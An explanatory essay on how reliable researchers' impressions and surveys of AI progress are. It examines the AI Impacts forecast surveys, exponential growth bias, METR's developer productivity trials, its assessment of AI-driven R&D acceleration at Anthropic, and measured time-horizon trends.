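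Grace also considered the inside view, which tends to make people name a date that is much too early when asked for a project's finish date. A question about past progress might correct for this by making them extrapolate from the record. If so, the distance answers should remain later than the date answers however many people reply. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues extrapolated a median of 19 years from the distance answers, which was earlier than the 24 years for HLMI when they asked directly. Asking about distance therefore doesn't reliably remove optimism, and both figures may still be too early.

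She also suggests that a researcher might measure the distance covered on an ordinary scale, expect it to grow exponentially, and still answer "no" to the question about acceleration because the growth rate isn't changing. The answer "10%, no acceleration" would then be compatible with a wait of 17 years.

The time horizon shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose human level in some field means a horizon of 1,024 hours, and in twenty years the field has gone from 1 hour to 32. A researcher who counts hours will say the field has covered 3% of the distance and has 640 years left at a constant rate, while one who counts doublings will say it has completed five out of ten and has twenty years left. Neither Hanson nor AI Impacts told respondents which scale to use, so a low percentage may reflect slow progress or just a habit of counting in hours.

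Grace's remaining explanations are harder to test. Researchers may expect a few fast subfields to produce the full range of human skills without help from the slow ones, or they may know of reasons to expect an acceleration that the record doesn't yet show. She also allowed that one of the questions might be so hard that the answers mean nothing.

In later surveys, more than half of respondents still said progress was faster in the second half of their careers (56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023). Across the three survey years, only 10% to 18% said the first half was faster. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress has accelerated. But if respondents judged progress on a linear scale, exponential growth at a constant rate would produce the same answers.

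### Four surveys about dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when they expect advances in AI. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. For the fourth survey, it sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024, again to authors from six venues, and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

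The table gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

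These years are calculated from the survey answers and may not match any one person's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, either by saying how likely the event was within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years, or by saying when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. These choices seem to have little effect on the dates for HLMI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers by another method in *Forecasting AI Progress* and got 2058 instead of 2061. A first report on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), gives 2059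 where the final paper gives 2060.

The FAOL dates are much less reliable. Respondents who assigned probabilities to fixed years usually went no further than fifty years ahead, so for them a date like 2116 is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The curve also assumes that the event is certain to happen eventually, which not every respondent believes.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the expected date of HLMI depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The two versions ask for the same forecast and people were assigned to them at random, so the difference comes from the question. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both versions.

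The expected date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The venues added in 2023 don't explain the jump, because researchers who published there had similar opinions to those from the earlier venues. The shift was large enough that even the version of the question that produces later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the two versions combined gave in 2022. Over the whole series, the expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18.

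A 50% date hides wide disagreement. The 2023 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. In each of the first three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it much sooner than those with degrees from North America, and differences in knowledge of AI seem unlikely to explain the gap.

When the same researchers are surveyed again, their forecasts can also move in the opposite direction to their profession's. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. As a group, they had moved their HLMI date from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be chance, but it gives no sign that three years of progress had led them to expect HLMI sooner.

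According to Portfolio, the latest results probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also predate every AI model released in 2025 and 2026.

### Whether physical work explains the gap

In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before machines could do every occupation. They may have taken "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. If so, the gap shows how far they expect robots to lag behind software, and the later date is the better guide to when machines will reach human level in physical as well as mental work.

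Some of the evidence supports this. Between the 2016 survey and the two later ones, the expected dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople became later, while the date for AI researchers became earlier. Unlike AI research, the other three jobs involve handling vehicles, bodies or goods.

A more recent poll asked only about mental work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and AI had advanced for nearly two years since the fourth AI Impacts survey. "A wide range" is also a lower bar than "every task",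 so leaving out physical work can't fully explain the earlier dates.

The respondents' forecasts for single tasks suggest that they did not see physical work as the main obstacle. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Laundry folding was among those expected early. Six milestones were so far in the future that the researchers charted them on a separate, longer time axis. Two were physical tasks, wiring a house and performing surgery. The other four were proving publishable theorems, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, writing a machine-learning paper and doing the whole job of an AI researcher.

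The task forecasts also fit badly with the HLMI date. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 median for solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, was 27 years. The median for HLMI, which covers every task, was three years shorter, at 24. Different respondents answered the two questions, and "every task" may not include problems that hardly any human can solve. But between 2022 and 2023 the dates for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. Respondents evidently didn't base their general dates on their views about particular skills.

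The definition seems to have made little difference to the dates researchers expected. The main group in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey considered a much easier target, machines that outperform the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. They gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the dates other researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for every task.

The two versions of the HLMI question show that wording moves the answers by many years. The FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs, which may have put difficult cases in respondents' minds, and it left out the assumption that science continues undisturbed. That omission could explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates only if respondents saw a high risk of disaster. For example, if FAOL had a 90% chance of arriving by 2116 with science undisturbed, the risk of a disruption lasting until then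 would have to be 44% to bring the chance down to one half.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander likens the gap to an American poll from 2010 in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". He thinks respondents without a settled opinion make one up on the spot, so small changes of wording have large effects. The history of the FAOL date supports his view. It moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier, and no event in robotics between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 could justify the 48-year revision.

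Physical work may well contribute to the 69-year gap, as the dates for surgeons and truck drivers suggest, but the gap is not the profession's estimate of how far robots trail software. The researchers who ran the surveys don't know what causes it. Asking a question that leaves out physical occupations would be a direct way to find out.

### Predictions for laundry, LEGO and computer code

Some forecasts for single tasks can already be checked because their dates have passed. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 median dates for 32 milestones with what AI had achieved by 2023. These are the three physical milestones from that list and four that involve text or code.

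| Milestone | Forecast of 2016 | Forecast of 2022 | Achieved by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | No |
| Beat the best humans in a 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | No |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, in 2023 |
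| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | Yes, in 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, in 2022 |

In 2016 the respondents expected robots to fold laundry before AI reached any of the text and code milestones in the table. By late 2026 the date they gave had passed more than five years earlier, and the towel-folding robot that Gobano Robotics advertises still worked at about two thirds of a person's pace. The forecasts for LEGO and the race ran until 2026, so the 2023 result doesn't show that they were wrong. The race is also a poor guide to housework because running doesn't require picking anything up.

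The programming forecast was wrong in the other direction. AI wrote such routines five years before the date forecast in 2016, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was completing half of the software tasks that take people about 12 hours. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028, which now looks cautious if anything.

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 respondents had placed too early and six that they had placed too late. Researchers were too optimistic about some software as well as robots. The milestones they placed too early included telephone banking and the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, none of which needs a robot. Their dates for mathematics were so distant that the profession soon abandoned them. The expected date for success in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, moved from 2051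 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the next.

The 2022 respondents did much worse on text. According to the judges whose verdicts Alexander reports, ChatGPT met five of the milestones within months of the survey, while the median forecasts for those five had been four to ten years. Respondents even gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as 2027 for winning at poker, which AI did in 2019. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2.

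Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds right for a hard problem, largely regardless of the year. If they did only that, every forecast would slip by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas forecasts based on a fixed date wouldn't slip at all. The median slip was three years, halfway between. The laundry forecast slipped by five and a half years, so in 2022 the task was still about five years away, as it had been in 2016. A forecast made this way looks accurate if the event happens to occur at the end of the first wait, as with the history essay in 2023, but badly wrong if people are asked again just before the event.

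Researchers know their field's present results better than outsiders do, but the dates they give partly reflect how difficult they think a task is, which limits how much the surveys can contribute to a forecast. If respondents give 2027 for laundry and 2032 for a running robot, they probably think running is harder, but their answers give little reason to expect a five-year gap between the two.

### What Hanson's method would have predicted for language

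The distance method can be tested in hindsight on language processing, because Hanson's list contains two estimates for it from before the rise of large language models. In 2013 the computer scientist Claire Cardie put the field's progress over twenty years at 20%. Peter Norvig, then at Google, agreed a year later. He thought that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in that time, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated 10% for language and said that progress was accelerating.

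If progress continued at a constant rate, language processing would reach human level in 2093 by Cardie's estimate and in 2196 by Kautz's. By Cardie's figures, the field should have been 29% of the way there in 2022, when ChatGPT began to answer open-ended questions well enough to satisfy the judges. Whether AI has reached human level in everything language researchers study depends on the tests one chooses, but it has plainly gone much further than 29% of the way, including in the deep question answering that Norvig had singled out as distant.

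If the distance had doubled every five years, the same two estimates would have given dates of about 2025 and 2033. Those dates are a far better forecast, but nobody in 2013 had grounds to choose a doubling time of five years over ten or twenty. With a doubling time of twenty years, Cardie's 20% gives 2059. The acceleration column was also of limited help, because it has no entry for Cardie, and by the time Kautz reported acceleration in language, others on the list had reported it in robotics and in robotic grasping.

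Language also comes to mind as a test case because it advanced quickly. A fair test of Hanson's method would follow every subfield on his list, including those that advanced as slowly as predicted. Still, a single case is enough to show that a low percentage after twenty years doesn't guarantee a wait of generations. The 2014 estimate for grasping, under 1%, implies nearly two thousand years at a constant rate, or a date of 2047 or later if the distance covered doubles every five years. Choosing between these projections requires knowing how fast robots' manipulation skills are improving now, which can't be learned from opinions about the past twenty years.

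## Why researchers perceive rapid growth, and how such perceptions have tested

Researchers' survey answers start as impressions they form at work. Several features of that work would make AI seem to be advancing quickly even if most of its abilities were improving slowly. Experimenters have tested some such impressions by comparing people's beliefs with measured times or a series of numbers.

### What researchers see at work

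AI researchers write a lot of code, and language models have become much better at coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code a typical engineer merged into the company's programs each day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, so the company's engineers have seen their jobs change within a couple of years.

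Most people haven't noticed such rapid progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relays a report that better models make little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because earlier ones already answered everyday questions well enough. Over the same year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to nearly three hours. A programmer who gives a model a morning's work will notice that change, but someone who asks it which film to watch won't. Researchers' impression of rapid growth therefore reflects real progress, but in a kind of work at which models happen to be improving quickly.

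Researchers also move into fields that are doing well. Suppose ten fields have 100 researchers each, and only one field is advancing fast. If that field grows to 1,000 people while the others stay the same size, the share of researchers who see rapid progress around them rises from 10% to 53%, even though the other nine fields are as slow as before. This may partly explain why newcomers implied shorter timelines than veterans in the 2016 survey.

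The volume of research is growing too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and more than 242,000 in 2023. The annual count grew about 9% a year, doubling roughly every eight years. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose much faster, from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025. At that rate they would double in a little over two years.

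If one paper in a thousand is startling, doubling the number of papers published each month doubles the number of startling results. That doesn't mean the machines are improving twice as fast, because later papers may each add less than earlier ones. Frequent product releases can have a similar effect. A company that spreads a year's improvement over twelve models instead of two makes six times as many announcements about the same progress.

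Commercial interest is another reason for caution. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Rapid progress makes a company more attractive to investors but also strengthens the case for regulation, so a company can have reason to overstate or understate its progress. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded, according to KSL, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

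### How people extrapolate exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how far exponential growth will go. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extrapolate number series or graphs by intuition. One series, presented as a yearly pollution index, ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 five years later. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer.

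Wagenaar and Sagaria modelled the error mainly as people using too small an exponent. If someone treats five years of growth as two and a half, their forecast for the pollution index is about 1,800, or 8% of the correct value. The error was larger when growth was faster. Neither explaining exponential growth to the participants nor their everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) reports a related error in people's finances. The survey they used, conducted in America in 1983, asked households to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then to say how much they would repay in total and what interest rate this implied. About 98% gave a rate that was too low. For example, a total of $1,200 looks like 20% interest, but because the debt shrinks every month, the true annual rate is about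 35%. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists allowed for many other differences.

The next table shows how much the bias depends on the speed of growth. In this example, a quantity now stands at 1 and an observer adds last year's gain five more times.

| Doubling time | True value after 5 years | Observer's forecast | Forecast as a share of the truth |
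|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 1 year | 32 | 3.5 | 11% |
| 4 months | 32,768 | 5.4 | 0.02% |

The observer's estimate is too low in every row, but only slightly when growth is slow. Suppose software abilities double every year and robots' abilities double every five years, and both start at 1. After five years, software will be at sixteen times the level of robots, but the observer expects it to be at only about twice their level. This bias would therefore make the observer miss most of the difference between the two fields.

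Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025) that people see a model make mistakes in its code and wrongly conclude that it will never work at human level, although a few years earlier no model could have attempted the job. He compares them with people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because case numbers were still low. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work independently for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

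METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, earlier than he had predicted. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and an employer who lets someone work unsupervised for a day usually expects a higher rate.

The experiments can't establish whether AI is growing exponentially. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the correct answer because they chose a series that grew exponentially, whereas the shape of AI's growth is disputed. Schrittwieser's case therefore depends on METR's measurements, and the bias only helps explain why people might not believe them. His comparison with Covid-19 also shows the limits of extrapolation, since every wave of infections eventually slowed and peaked.

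The bias also doesn't explain all the errors in past forecasts. It could explain why some researchers in 2022 expected AI to take years to reach text milestones that ChatGPT met within months, but not why some in 2016 expected too much progress, predicting that robots would fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens, because people tend to forget what they failed to foresee. METR similarly had software developers record how much they expected AI to help before anyone measured the effect.

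### What METR's developer trials measured

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report METR's first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The participants were 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which would take an hour or two. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

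The developers estimated the effect of AI before and after the trial. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in working time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but a 20% speed-up lies far outside that range. After finishing the work, the developers still thought AI had saved them time. Outside experts were even less accurate, as economists had forecast a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers had forecast 38%.

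In this trial, programmers with years of experience misjudged whether AI had sped up or slowed down their own work, even though they had just finished the tasks. The trial does not establish that AI slows programmers down in general, because the developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the models dated from early 2025.

The trial tested only how well developers judge the time they save. A developer can be wrong about that and still be right that this year's model is better than last year's, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on how well developers judge improvement between models.

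METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The write-up reports time savings as negative "speedups", which are easy to misread. For the new developers, the estimated speedup was −4%, meaning that tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. For the returning developers, the estimate was 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

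Selection makes these figures hard to interpret. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial. Others took part but withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up half of a developer's working time, and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but the trial will find none if the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up.

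METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, perhaps by much more than the trial could measure, and it is redesigning the study. If the estimate for the returning developers is roughly right, their belief that AI saved them about 20% was false in early 2025 but close to the truth within a year. They would have given much the same answer in both periods, so researchers couldn't have detected the change from their answers alone.

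### More code does not mean proportionally more software

Even when people correctly sense that they are working faster, the step they have sped up may contribute little to the final product. In September 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The effect was smaller for measures closer to what users want.

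Anthropic makes a similar point about its own figure. It says that eight times as much merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Part of the difference between activity and output would remain even if all the extra code were good, because programming is only one step in building software. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

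1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

times as fast. When coding makes up half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double its pace. The remaining half might consist of deciding what to build, testing it and waiting for other people.

An engineer who codes all day will mainly notice the eightfold change, while the company's customers will notice the smaller one, if they notice any. The engineer's impression of the pace can therefore be correct for coding but much too high for the product.

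### Anthropic's measures of its own acceleration

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, which could speed up progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, by one of its measures, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Human staff still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

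That increase amounts to at least 4.7 doublings in six months. Two more doublings would take the share past 100%, which is impossible, so growth at this pace has to end soon whatever happens to the technology. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude led a quarter of the research but did it no faster than people, the company would advance at the same pace as before.

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025. They reported getting more done with AI but could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff put the average benefit far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they considered themselves about twelve times as productive with the company's most capable internal model as without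 AI. A few months earlier, they had said about half that for Claude Mythos 5.

The developer trial is a good reason to doubt such answers. *wunan's shortform*, by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used it to question an earlier set of Anthropic estimates with a median of twofold. METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

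The estimates could also be right about individual work without implying that the company moves twelve times as fast. By the formula above, if AI made 55% of the steps towards a new model twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, overall development would be about twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up but may still have to wait for a training run.

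Anthropic's official estimates were much lower than its staff's. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September the company still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

### METR's independent assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated the same question from inside Anthropic. It published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed around 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use.

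Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny and other secondary accounts report the doubling correctly, but it is a judgement with a wide margin of error.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. This comparison requires only an interval scale, and it doesn't show that the models became twice as capable.

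The estimates below vary with the data and method used. The figures from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the last two estimates.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
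| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). thezvi thinks the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

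The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much Lewis's objection about the missing vertical axis matters. Brinsa writes that the range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of these fit the data about equally well. If a time horizon had been doubling every six months and continued to track the index, it would now double every five and a half months at the low end of the range, a change hardly anyone would notice, and every two months at the high end.

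Bot Mutiny's account of the report gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The true acceleration is smaller than 1.9 under the first explanation, but not necessarily under the second.

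METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

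### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its details of possible bottlenecks. METR itself worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models.

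ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement only weakly confirms them, because he had access to the same evidence as METR, which readers lack.

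METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny notes that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Before seeing the data, the team had considered a large acceleration unlikely, since further gains usually require increasing effort. This makes it less likely that METR found only what it expected.

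METR's assessment differs less from Anthropic's own findings than the headlines suggest. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August risk report put the acceleration just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. That fits the public wording, "not yet" two, but the wording gives readers little idea of how close the estimate was. METR's assessment also covers a later period, and Anthropic's pace may have risen by then.

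In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The assessment is the best available evidence that progress at one leading company has accelerated. It suggests that the pace has probably risen, but can't show whether it has risen by a third or tripled. Its figures cover tasks with clear instructions and results that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

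### How much a researcher's impression is worth

Researchers are most reliable when they describe something specific that they have seen. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. That is good evidence that AI has changed how research happens there. A researcher who gives the same problem to successive models can also tell which one solves it, which is enough to rank them.

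The same employee would have much more trouble saying whether research now moves 1.3 or 3 times as fast. To answer, the employee would have to remember how long tasks used to take and guess how long they would take now without AI. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged such a comparison by a factor of about 1.5 on tasks they had just completed. The error is unlikely to be smaller over several years, as tasks and colleagues change.

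An impression of exponential growth is even harder to justify, because it requires an estimate of the pace in at least two periods. Someone who remembers abilities of 1, 2 and 4 at yearly intervals will see a steady doubling, but if the middle value was really 2.5, the growth was linear. An error of a fifth in one remembered value can therefore make linear growth look exponential, so a forecaster who wants to know the shape of the curve has to use dated measurements.

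Impressions from software work are weaker evidence about robots than about software. Programmers who say that models have transformed coding may never have seen a robot fail to grip an unfamiliar cup. Better coding tools may help robotics engineers, but they speed up only part of the work. If writing code takes up a fifth of the time needed to build a robot, even instant coding would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast. The rest would still depend on hardware, physical trials and real-world data.

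## Measured trends in computer tasks and driving

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) track progress in software and reasoning over time, and both show it speeding up around 2024. METR has also estimated time horizons for operating a computer by sight and for driving. The horizon for computer use was much shorter than the one for software but grew about as fast, while the horizon for driving grew much more slowly.

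### The time horizon from GPT-3.5 to Claude Mythos

Lee lists METR's estimates for five models, in round numbers. The last column shows how quickly the horizon must have doubled between one model and the next.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
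| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

A doubling time based on two models is very sensitive to errors in either. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the last entry could be anything from six weeks to eight months. Over the whole series, which is more informative, the horizon grew 1,440-fold in just under four years, doubling about every four and a half months.

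The LessWrong essay *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. The essay predicts that the slower pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the score for each attempt. That spending could grow very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but it can't once it is a large part.

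METR's older task set can't show whether that has happened. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus gives its horizon as up to 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point. METR also skips some models, and its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without an estimate.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Naam cites another estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to infer horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would be a doubling every five months, but the two figures come from different methods, so they are weak evidence of a slowdown.

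### Horizons at higher success rates

Models' horizons at 50% success can rise while their horizons at 80% stay about the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but managed only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with about four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

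Later models did better. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. If its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, the ratio between the two was back to four, although 16 hours may be too low.

METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the others because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. Marcus objects that nobody has the data to show this.

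### How far errors in the human times could change the trend

METR's analysis treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, although the figure often comes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those figures included. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so a doubling time of four months would stay between 3.6 and 4.4 months.

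The horizons themselves were less certain. METR averages the times from only successful human attempts, and accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias in the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If so, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the best models' horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

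### The ECI's recent pace

According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. GPT-5's score is defined as 150, so at these rates the best models would have reached about 168 to 170 by November 2026.

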